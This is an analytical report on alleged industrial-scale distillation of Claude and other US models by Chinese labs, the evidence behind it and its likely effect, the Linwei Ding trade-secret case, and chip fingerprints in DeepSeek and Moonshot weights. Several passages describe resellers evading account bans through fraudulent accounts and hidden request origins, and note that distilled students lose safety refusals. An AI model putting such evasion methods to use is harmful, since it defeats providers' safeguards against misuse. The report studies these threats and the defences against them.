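Graded answers help with reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model's good attempts. A program can check a sum, but an essay or a piece of advice needs a judge. A strong model can fill that role by scoring each of the student model's attempts against a list of criteria. The student then learns from its own scored attempts rather than from answers the strong model wrote.

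### The accusations in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft claimed that DeepSeek had partly trained its R1 model on ChatGPT (FDD, *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property*, 2026). On 12 February 2026, OpenAI told the House committee on China that DeepSeek was still trying to "free-ride" on American models, using "new, obfuscated methods" to get past its defences (Taipei Times, 2026). OpenAI said it had seen accounts associated with DeepSeek employees reach its models through intermediaries that hid where the requests came from. It also said DeepSeek employees had written code to collect answers automatically (The News, *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*).

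On 23 February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of holding more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to the start-up MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek.

In April, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused China and other foreign actors of industrial-scale distillation in a memo (ASIS's *Distillation AI Systems*). That same month, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute told the House committee on China that Google and xAI had made similar accusations. In June, Anthropic told two senators in a letter that operators affiliated with Alibaba had held 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June.

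By September, Anthropic's figures had grown several times over. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes campaigns by seven Chinese companies and gives counts for five of them:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
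| Zhipu (also called Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

The five counts add up to about 190 million. They cover different periods, which makes DeepSeek look smaller than it was, because its daily rate during those two weeks was about half of Alibaba's average. Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or over 800 per account. Alibaba's June count overlaps with its September count, so the two can't be added.

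Many of these exchanges did more than provide training data. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's replies, and saved exchanges for training. Some of the requests DeepSeek allegedly passed on contained working passwords for a Russian government database. Zhipu mostly used Claude to clean up text it had already collected. The phone maker Xiaomi allegedly replayed its users' conversations through Claude to produce better versions.

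Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so customers there go through resellers, often called transfer stations. A reseller runs large numbers of accounts, some opened with false identities or stolen payment details, and forwards its customers' requests through them. When Anthropic bans one account, the reseller switches to another. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Some resellers also keep copies of the conversations and sell them, and banning an account does not undo those sales. Anthropic says SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, bought such transcripts through data vendors.

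On 8 September the US government made its most detailed accusation, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), by the NSA (the main US signals intelligence service), CISA (the civilian cyber-defence agency) and the FBI (the federal police). The agencies said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They described distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy and "not merely a supplement".

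### What outsiders can check

*DistillGuard* (2026) points out that a single request made for distillation looks like any other. Anthropic identifies distillation campaigns from patterns across many accounts, such as thousands of near-identical prompts aimed at one skill, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. To link a campaign to a company, it compares internet addresses and the technical data attached to requests, and sometimes asks other companies whether they have seen the same users.

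Some of these links sound strong. Anthropic says it traced the DeepSeek accounts in its February report to particular researchers, and that data in Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. Within 24 hours of a new Claude model's release, MiniMax allegedly redirected nearly half its traffic to that model, while still training its own. Other links are probably harder to establish. One of the account pools that Alibaba allegedly used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so Anthropic had to work out which exchanges belonged to which company.

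Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat this analysis without the logs. SCSP, a Washington think tank, wants to protect the American lead in AI, but its report *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026) still describes the counts as the provider's allegations, which no one has independently verified. Anthropic could resolve much of the doubt about the counts by letting an outside auditor examine a sample of the logs under a confidentiality agreement.

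Public release dates show that some of the agencies' dates are wrong. The agencies list twelve American models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. Three of them, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, did not come out until August and September 2025. Most of the others came out after the first version of R1, which was released in January 2025, though DeepSeek could have used them for later updates. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published for anyone to use.

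The agencies also say Moonshot used significant amounts of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. Lambert thinks Fable 5 came too late to have had much effect on K3. Anthropic's September report mentions Fable in only one distillation case, apparently Zhipu's, and says the company gave up on Fable because of the model's safeguards. The agencies published few underlying records, so errors and conflicts like these in the parts that can be checked give readers less reason to trust the rest, though they don't show that the campaigns never happened.

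Some Chinese models say they are Claude when asked, which is another sign of copying that outsiders can see. Lambert explains that a model trained to predict Claude's text will also learn how Claude describes itself. This makes training on Claude's answers likely, but it doesn't show how many answers a company used or how it got them, and Claude's conversations also circulate openly on the web.

### How much a student gains

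The best public evidence comes from models whose developers distilled them openly. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares DeepSeek's R1 with smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family that were trained on R1's answers. The comparison uses AIME, a school mathematics competition, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four choices each, so guessing would score 25 percent on GPQA.

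| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student keeps most of its teacher's ability on MATH but does little better than guessing in science. Methods for solving familiar kinds of problem seem to transfer well even to a tiny model, but broad knowledge transfers badly, probably because a small model can't store much of it. Epoch AI estimates that without distillation, reaching the same GPQA score would have taken several times as much pretraining compute, and reaching the same MATH score would have taken a hundred times as much or more. A company that reports only its maths results can therefore make distillation look far more powerful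 than it is.

Epoch AI thinks distillation could reduce the computing power needed severalfold across a wide range of tasks, but probably not tenfold. It calls its evidence, which includes Olmo 3 and OpenAI's "mini" models, patchy. Olmo 3 beat comparable open models with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one of the methods its developers used. The mini models are probably several times smaller than the models they were distilled from. Human judges preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 percent of the time, although the mini models do worse on questions that require a lot of knowledge.

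Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. If Epoch AI is right, distillation considerably narrows a gap of that size but does not close it.

The number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much the copying lab benefits. Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and calculated that the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February report contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. The comparable training set for Olmo 3 had 20 billion, so the exchanges contained enough to improve a model meaningfully. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to matter. On the same assumption, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, about 75 to 190 times as many as the Olmo 3 set.

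That is far more than this stage of training seems to need. Lambert puts a typical set at about a million prompts with good answers, and says finding the prompts is often the hardest part. Some of the surplus is probably repetition, because an agent sends much of the same conversation again at every step. Alibaba may also have thrown most of the answers away and kept the best. Its engineers also allegedly used Claude for ordinary work, including building training environments and researching model design.

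This last use could matter more than the copied answers. Zhipu allegedly had Claude write practice tasks, solve them and filter training data, and SenseTime allegedly had it write the code for distillation and monitor training runs. American laboratories use their own models in similar ways. A Chinese company that does this gets some of the research speed-up that American companies get from their models, and counting training tokens would not measure that benefit.

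Reinforcement learning limits what copying can do, because a student model learns best from its own attempts, which it has to generate on its developer's chips. Lambert argues in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* (2026) that the teacher model's answers now mostly give the student a start in a new field, and that most of the improvement then comes from a long process of filtering and reinforcement learning. As companies spend more on that process, distillation's share of the final performance falls. Lambert doubts that Chinese companies use the strongest American models as graders on a large scale, since it would cost too much and the grades are unreliable.

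Developers of open models have repeatedly found that answers from a smaller model improved the model they were training more than answers from the strongest one did. Open-weight models are also becoming good enough to supply such answers, so a Chinese company that lost access to Claude could use an open-weight model instead.

Anthropic says that in its own research, distillation brought significant gains in coding, agentic work and reasoning with fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies collected, but it gives no figures. The claim fits Lambert's view that a laboratory new to a field can gain a lot quickly, but it doesn't show that the gain lasts once rivals have trained their own models in that field.

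### Is distillation the core of Chinese strategy?

The agencies infer from the "sheer scale" and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of the companies' work. For the reasons above, scale is weak evidence of that. Chinese companies also seem to need a great deal of computing power of their own. Exporters sought licences to sell them more than 3 million H200-class chips in six months. Epoch AI finds that MiniMax and Zhipu use much more computing power for experiments than for the runs that produce their final models, and a company that mainly copied would have little use for so many experiments.

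The timing is harder to interpret. According to SCSP's reading of Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025. The agencies say the campaigns have gone on since at least late 2024, so it is unclear how much copying took place while the gap was closing. The gap then widened to about 9 points by November 2025, even though the alleged campaigns continued. A later comparison of Fable 5 with Kimi K3 puts it at 5 points. SCSP cautions that such scores can't separate the effect of copying from Chinese companies' own progress.

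*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) disputes the importance of distillation on technical grounds. It accepts that training on a stronger model's answers is an efficient way to start teaching a model to reason, but argues that these answers are far from the main cause of Chinese progress and that losing them would not slow it much. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* expects that a cut-off would be a temporary setback, mainly for independent laboratories, because large technology companies have plenty of their own data. Yet Anthropic attributes by far the most exchanges to Alibaba, one of the largest of these companies, so even companies with other options evidently find Claude's answers useful.

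The agencies' claim is more plausible for particular skills. In its February report, Anthropic alleged that MiniMax ran a campaign targeting coding and tool use. Claude was ahead in both, and distillation may well have been central to how MiniMax's models learned them. For Chinese AI development as a whole, the evidence better supports calling distillation "an important supplement" than "core".

On the day of the advisory, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said, "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us," according to AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*. Copying mainly helps a company catch up, but a model trained on another model's answers can overtake it if its developer goes on training it well. Lambert's example is Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, which learned from the larger Opus and for a time was the better model.

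Stopping distillation completely would be difficult. Anthropic now gives customers a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text, but the student models in *The Distillation Game* still learned something from summaries. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) describes a way to make reasoning traces less useful for training by rewriting good reasoning after the teacher model has produced it. Students learned less from the rewritten traces, even fairly capable ones. Telling the teacher to write unhelpful traces hardly worked. The agencies recommend altering answers to suspected distillers in a similar way, though a provider that suspects the wrong customer would sell that customer worse answers.

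A company could also keep its strongest models to itself. Chinese companies would then have only older models to copy, as they would if American companies paused development.

### The Chinese reply and the accusers' interests

China's Commerce Ministry answered the advisory a day later, calling the accusations baseless and describing distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, including American ones (National Law Review, *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation*, 2026). It also accused the US government of using its security agencies to protect private companies, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese firms (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026). The Foreign Ministry attributed China's progress to self-reliance.

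The companies have said little. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to AP's questions about the advisory. When Anthropic accused Alibaba in June, the state-run Global Times quoted Tian Feng, who called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). Tian used to run a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused three months later.

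The ministry's general defence of distillation doesn't address much of the American complaint, which is about false identities, stolen payment details and broken terms of use. If these things happened as Anthropic says, they were wrong regardless of what the customer did with the answers. But the ministry's objection about evidence is reasonable, because the accusers have published mostly conclusions.

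The accusers also stand to gain, because cheap Chinese open-weight models compete directly with the products of OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic asked Congress to help American laboratories share information, to close gaps in the chip controls and to punish Chinese laboratories that distil American models, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. But the accusations could also hurt Anthropic, since investors might worry about a company whose product rivals can copy. In June, when Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, asked how well it could defend its lead against Chinese rivals.

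Anthropic, which has long supported export controls, argues that distillation hides how well they work. It says observers see good Chinese models and conclude that the controls have failed, when much of the progress came from American models. The experiments so far don't support quite so large a role for distillation. Anthropic also argues that distilling at scale takes advanced chips. This is true of training the student model, but the teacher model's answers come from chips in Anthropic's own data centres or those of its cloud partners. Lambert describes distillation as a way to buy computing power when money is easier to get than chips, and as far easier to arrange than smuggling tens of thousands of chips.

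The company also gives a security reason. Its models refuse to help with biological weapons or serious cyberattacks, and a student model that learns their skills is unlikely to learn the refusals. If the student's developer then publishes the weights, anyone can use the model.

Critics reply that American companies also built their models on other people's work. Anthropic's first accusations, in February, drew mockery on these grounds (Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*). Music publishers are suing the company for copying song lyrics to train Claude. One suit covers more than 20,000 songs and seeks over $3 billion. Anthropic says its copying was fair use, an exception in US copyright law.

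American companies learn from Chinese models too. Thinking Machines, an American start-up, used text generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in the early training of its Inkling model, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). This was legal because Moonshot publishes K2.5's weights and allows such use, while OpenAI and Anthropic forbid the equivalent with GPT and Claude. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, describes an odd result of this difference. If Chinese models did learn from Claude, an American company can lawfully learn from Claude through those models, but not directly.

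### The theft of files from Google

In January 2026, a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of stealing the company's files. Unlike the claims about distillation, the evidence against him has been tested at trial.

Between May 2022 and April 2023 Ding copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal cloud account (San Jose Inside's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*). The material described Google's own AI chips, its systems built on graphics chips, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. While still at Google, he discussed becoming technology chief of a Chinese start-up, Rongshu, and then founded his own company in China, Zhisuan. Zhisuan claimed in one document that it had experience with Google's platform of ten thousand chips and only needed to "replicate and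 upgrade it" (Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*). Prosecutors said that while he was in China promoting Zhisuan, he had an intern use his badge several times so he would seem to be in the office.

The jury found Ding guilty on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding intended or knew this (Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026)). In his ruling, Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (quoted in Atkins's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* (2026)).

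On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. The standard range was zero to six months, which Chhabria thought too low for such a brazen theft (NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*). Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine (Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*). In October the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess (2026), in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Ding is appealing his conviction (MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

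Claude's answers can teach a Chinese laboratory's model to write better code, while Google's files could help its engineers get thousands of chips to work together, which Huawei's customers have struggled to do. Someone would still have to obtain the chips and adapt the software to them. Zhisuan had little time to use the files, because it was still describing its plans in November 2023 and prosecutors charged Ding four months later.

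In the advisory, the agencies say the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the distillation campaigns, but they have not had to prove it. The espionage ruling in Ding's case suggests that such links to Beijing can be hard to prove. Even with documents, witnesses and an 11-day trial, prosecutors could not prove that he meant to help the Chinese government.

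## DeepSeek: what is known about how its models were trained

DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou founded by the hedge-fund manager Liang Wenfeng, has published unusually detailed figures about its training. In December 2024 it said, plausibly, that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia chips of a type that was legal to sell to China until October 2023. Critics have since claimed that the company had tens of thousands of restricted chips, and that it trained its next model, V4, on smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips. The smuggling has not been proved, but V4's published weights contain strong evidence that DeepSeek had access to Blackwells.

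### The figures for V3

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a sparse model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens using 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. The company measured the work in chip-hours (one chip running for one hour) and assumed that each cost $2 to rent.

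| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.01 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek's figures are consistent with each other. It says pretraining took 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens, so 14.8 trillion tokens would take 2,664,000 chip-hours. On 2,048 chips, that is about 54 days, which fits its statement that pretraining took less than two months.

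The usual formula for the size of a training run gives:

6 × 37 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

Dividing by the total chip-hours gives the speed of each chip:

3.3 × 10^24 ÷ (2,788,000 × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 3.3 × 10^14 operations per second

That is about 33 percent of the H800's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, or 35 percent if only the pretraining hours count. Both are ordinary values for a large run. DeepSeek did most of the work in 8-bit arithmetic, which the chip runs twice as fast, so this speed was even easier to reach. A result of 80 percent would have suggested that DeepSeek used chips it had not disclosed.

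Still, a company that invented its figures could easily make them agree. Anyone can count the parameters, because the weights are public, but outsiders cannot check the number of tokens or chip-hours. In January 2026 Representative John Moolenaar wrote, citing company records, that Nvidia had given DeepSeek technical support in using its H800s (Bloomberg's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026)). He was criticizing Nvidia, but his account also suggests that DeepSeek really was working with H800s.

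### What the $5.6 million leaves out

DeepSeek said that the $5.6 million covered only V3's official training run and excluded earlier research and ablation experiments, in which developers change one part of a model to see its effect. Many people nonetheless took the figure for the cost of developing V3.

Together, those experiments can use a lot of computing power. To test 8-bit training, DeepSeek trained a model similar in size to its older V2 on about a trillion tokens. V2 had about 21 billion active parameters, so one such run took about 1.3 × 10^23 operations, or 4 percent of the computing power used for V3's pretraining. DeepSeek also needed a 16-bit run for comparison.

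The figure also excludes salaries and the price of the chips. DeepSeek says it never had to go back to an earlier version of the model during the official run, but any number of attempts could have failed before that run. The 5,000 hours of post-training presumably don't include training the R1-type model whose reasoning DeepSeek distilled into V3. The NSA, CISA and FBI call the $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of data that DeepSeek allegedly took from American models. But it was only an estimate of chip rental, so it doesn't include the cost of any data.

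The figure of 2,048 chips does not show how many the company owned. In a paper on R1 published in *Nature* in September 2025, DeepSeek acknowledged that it also had A100s and had used them in preparatory work.

### The claim of 50,000 hidden chips

The figure of 50,000 seems to go back to Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, who wrote in November 2024 that DeepSeek had more than 50,000 Hopper chips. Hopper is the Nvidia generation that includes the H100 as well as the H800 and H20, which were made for China. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the American data company Scale AI, told CNBC that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s and couldn't talk about them because of the export controls. Wang gave no evidence, and his version implied that DeepSeek had obtained the chips illegally, while most of the chips in Patel's count were legal.

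SemiAnalysis corrected this later that month, estimating that DeepSeek had access to about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, with H20s making up most of the rest. If the rest were 30,000 H20s, the total would be about 24,500 H100-equivalents, half of what Wang's version implies. Most of the chips would also have been lawful. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers legally bought about 116,000 H800s before the October 2023 ban and about 1.5 million H20s before April 2025, so DeepSeek's share of either would have been modest.

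In June 2025 a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had large volumes of H100s. Nvidia replied that its review indicated DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. DeepSeek did not respond. Only the H100s would be a legal problem, and even those might have been in a rented data centre abroad.

The claim of 50,000 H100s is therefore unsupported, while the estimate of 50,000 Hopper chips is reasonable but unconfirmed. Neither contradicts the V3 report, because a company can own 50,000 chips and use 2,048 of them for one run. DeepSeek may have used most of the others to run models for users or to do the experiments that the $5.6 million figure leaves out.

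### Reports of smuggled Blackwells

The second accusation began with an article in the technology publication The Information in December 2025. Its unnamed sources said DeepSeek was developing its next model with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, smuggled through countries that could legally buy them. The smugglers allegedly installed the chips in data centres there, waited until the server makers had inspected them, then dismantled the equipment and shipped it to China (Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025)).

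Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of such "phantom datacenters" and received no tips about them. It called the story far-fetched but promised to pursue any tip (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia decries far-fetched reports of smuggling in face of DeepSeek training reports*). The dummy servers in the Super Micro case, which came to light three months later, make Nvidia's objection much weaker, though they don't confirm the DeepSeek story.

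The *Wall Street Journal* gave a narrower account in January 2026. According to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly had to fall back on Nvidia chips for new model*, DeepSeek first tried chips from Huawei and other Chinese makers, was unhappy with the results, and switched to allegedly smuggled Nvidia chips for some of the training.

In February a senior Trump administration official, also unnamed, told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained the model on Blackwells, which were probably in its data centre in Inner Mongolia. The Straits Times' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* reports that the official would not say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips. Nvidia declined to comment and DeepSeek did not respond. The Chinese embassy objected to the "expansive use of export controls" but did not address the claim.

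All three accounts rest on anonymous sources, and none came with documents. Some of the sources may be the same people, so the accounts are weaker evidence than three independent confirmations would be.

### Traces in V4's weights

DeepSeek released the model in April 2026 as V4, in a large version called Pro and a smaller one called Flash. The official had predicted that the company would remove any technical signs of American chips, but it seems to have missed some. In November the researcher Will DePue published the first technical evidence in Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*.

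Before training starts, a program fills the model with random-looking numbers. It computes them from a single starting number, called a seed, and divides the work among the chip's processing units. The number of units affects which value ends up where. In DePue's simplified example, the first of 48 units fills positions 1, 49 and 97, while the first of 40 units fills positions 1, 41 and 81. Training then changes almost all the numbers. The few it leaves unchanged, such as those for tokens that never appear in the training text, still show the original arrangement.

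DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seed and arrangement for ones that reproduced the surviving numbers. V3 and V4-Flash had the same seed but different arrangements. DePue then ran the standard software on real chips. A Blackwell B300 exactly reproduced 445 of the 469 rows tested from V4-Flash, and an H100 reproduced the surviving numbers in V3. Neither chip could reproduce the other model's numbers, and changing the seed by one destroyed the match, according to Kasanmascheff's *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*. The matches are therefore very unlikely to be coincidental.

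The surviving numbers can be used to identify only the chip that created the starting values. Developers normally create these values on the machines they are about to train on, and DePue's method gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. In principle, though, DeepSeek could have created the starting values on one rented Blackwell and done all the training on other chips. An AMD chip with half its units switched off can also produce the same arrangement as a Blackwell, but DePue ruled this out for V4-Flash and considers it very unlikely for V4-Pro.

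DeepSeek therefore almost certainly had access to Blackwells, and it probably trained V4 on them. The weights can't show where the chips were. If the chips were in Inner Mongolia, someone broke US export rules, but renting them in Malaysia would probably have been legal at the time.

V4-Pro fits the smuggling story less well than V4-Flash. V4-Flash matches the B200 or B300, which Nvidia's partners sell in servers of eight, while V4-Pro matches the GB200 or GB300, which mostly come in racks of 72. The Information's sources said smugglers preferred the eight-chip servers because they are easier to move unnoticed. DeepSeek may have rented the larger systems abroad, although Chinese loan filings show that at least one 72-chip rack reached Shanghai.

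### V4 and the models after it

DeepSeek disclosed less about V4's hardware than about V3's. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives the parameter counts, token counts and learning rates, but unlike the V3 report, it has no table of chip-hours or section on the computing cluster. The size of the training runs is still easy to calculate from the parameter and token counts. *Kimi K2* (2025) gives the same kinds of figures for an earlier Moonshot model, so the two companies' runs can be compared.

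| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | H800, disclosed |
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | H800, disclosed |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | B200 or B300, inferred |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | GB200 or GB300, inferred |

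Training V4-Pro took about three times as many operations as training V3. DePue estimates that this required 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwell chips for two to three months, though the number of chips could be from 750 to 6,000. A cluster of that size is small by American standards and could be built from a few hundred eight-chip servers.

DeepSeek could have pretrained V4-Pro without Blackwells. At the speed it reached with V3, its 2,048 H800s would have finished the job in a little over five months. The newer chips saved time, which matters a lot to a company with competitors to keep up with, but V4 doesn't prove that a Chinese laboratory needs Blackwells to train a model of this size.

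DeepSeek has since released updates. *Reasoning is topologically simple* (2026) lists scores on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities: 149.1 for the original V4-Pro, 155.3 for its August version, and 154.9 for the newer V4.1 Flash. If the August version uses the same pretrained model as the original, as its name suggests, the whole gain came from post-training. The formula for pretraining doesn't count post-training, so it probably understates the total for recent models by more than it did for V3.

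DeepSeek now wants to train on Chinese chips. Liang told investors that he expected Huawei to start delivering training chips as early as the fourth quarter of 2026, according to two people cited in The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) cites a November report in STAR Market Daily, a Chinese newspaper, that DeepSeek would train its next model, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips. If training V5 takes three times as many operations as training V4-Pro, it would need about 12,500 of Huawei's 950DT chips for 90 days, at 30 percent utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic.

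Huawei could probably supply that many chips, but DeepSeek's earlier attempt to train a model on Ascend chips failed. Two more recent results are encouraging but limited. DeepSeek tested one of V4's methods for dividing work among chips on both Nvidia and Huawei hardware, and reported speed-ups for running models. A Huawei-led team also says it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model on 1,000 Ascend 910Cs (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). But pretraining is a much bigger job than post-training, which took only 0.2 percent of the chip-hours for V3.

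### Moonshot and Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a sparse model with 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active. It says that new methods and better data made training about 2.5 times as efficient as for K2, so the same improvement took about 40 percent of the computing power. Moonshot measured this itself, and part of the gain comes from data it has not released.

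Moonshot had named the H800 as its training chip for K2 and K2.5. Unemployment Labs lists no such disclosure for K3, but the model's surviving numbers match a GB200 or GB300. DePue tested 13 rows, and a rented GB200 reproduced all of them. The estimate for K3 is 2,000 to 3,000 Blackwells, so its training run was probably about as large as V4-Pro's or somewhat larger.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had already accused Moonshot publicly, writing on 22 July that the company had "acquired GB300-equipped servers and has accessed GB300s in Thailand", probably for training. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that neither Nvidia nor Moonshot answered requests for comment. DePue's result supports Kratsios's claim about the type of chip. Of the two actions he alleged, only acquiring the servers would clearly have needed a US licence. *China's Moonshot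 AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* (Ferreira, 2026) points out that if Moonshot brought Blackwells into China, it also got around Beijing's own import controls.

No single supplier had enough Blackwell chips for K3, so Moonshot combined capacity from at least two Chinese cloud companies, The Information's sources said, according to Asianet Newsable's *China's Moonshot Reportedly Seeks Access To More NVDA Blackwell Chips*. The chips may have been outside China, because Chinese cloud companies also run data centres abroad. Moonshot's engineers improved the network between the data centres so that the chips could be used together for training. If this is right, chips at separate sites may be more useful for large training runs than the number at any one site suggests.

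Moonshot reportedly runs K3 for its users largely on H20s. Within 48 hours of the launch, the company had so little capacity left that it stopped accepting new subscribers.

### Original methods

V3 took relatively little compute to train, mainly because it is so sparse. Meta reported using about 31 million H100-hours to train its Llama 3.1 model, which uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token and learned from a similar amount of text. That is 11 times V3's total, and Llama also uses 11 times as many parameters per token. Sparse models are an older idea that Google researchers did much to develop. DeepSeek's achievement was training a very sparse model quickly and reliably on chips with slow links between them.

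A sparse model contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token to the few with the highest scores for it. If too many tokens go to the same experts, some chips are overloaded while others sit idle. Developers usually discourage this with a penalty during training, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead added an adjustable number to each expert's score, which affected only which tokens the expert received. After every training step, a program slightly lowered this number for overloaded experts and raised it for underused ones.

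Sending tokens between experts on different machines took about as long as the calculations themselves, so chips could have spent half their time waiting. DeepSeek wrote a scheduling method, DualPipe, that moves the data for one batch while the chips process another. DeepSeek also limited each token to at most four machines. Handling the data traffic took up 20 of each chip's 132 processing units, leaving them unavailable for calculations. The US rules of 2022 had weakened the chips' ability to exchange data, and DeepSeek's engineers worked around much of that limitation.

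Training in 8-bit arithmetic was difficult, partly because such short numbers cover only a narrow range. One unusually large value can reduce the precision of all the others. DeepSeek scaled the numbers in small groups, so that a large value affects only its own group. It also found that the H800 rounds too much when it adds up long lists of 8-bit products, with errors of nearly 2 percent in one test. To reduce these errors, DeepSeek had the chip move the running total to a more precise format after every 128 products. In trials, the prediction error of a model trained this way stayed within 0.25 percent of that of a model trained in 16-bit arithmetic.

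V4's main advance is in handling long texts. A model normally stores data about every earlier token and reads all of it to produce each new one, which takes a lot of computation and memory when the text is a million tokens long. V4 compresses this data and reads only some of it in detail. At that length, V4-Pro needs 27 percent of the operations per token and 10 percent of the memory for stored data that DeepSeek's previous model, V3.2, needed.

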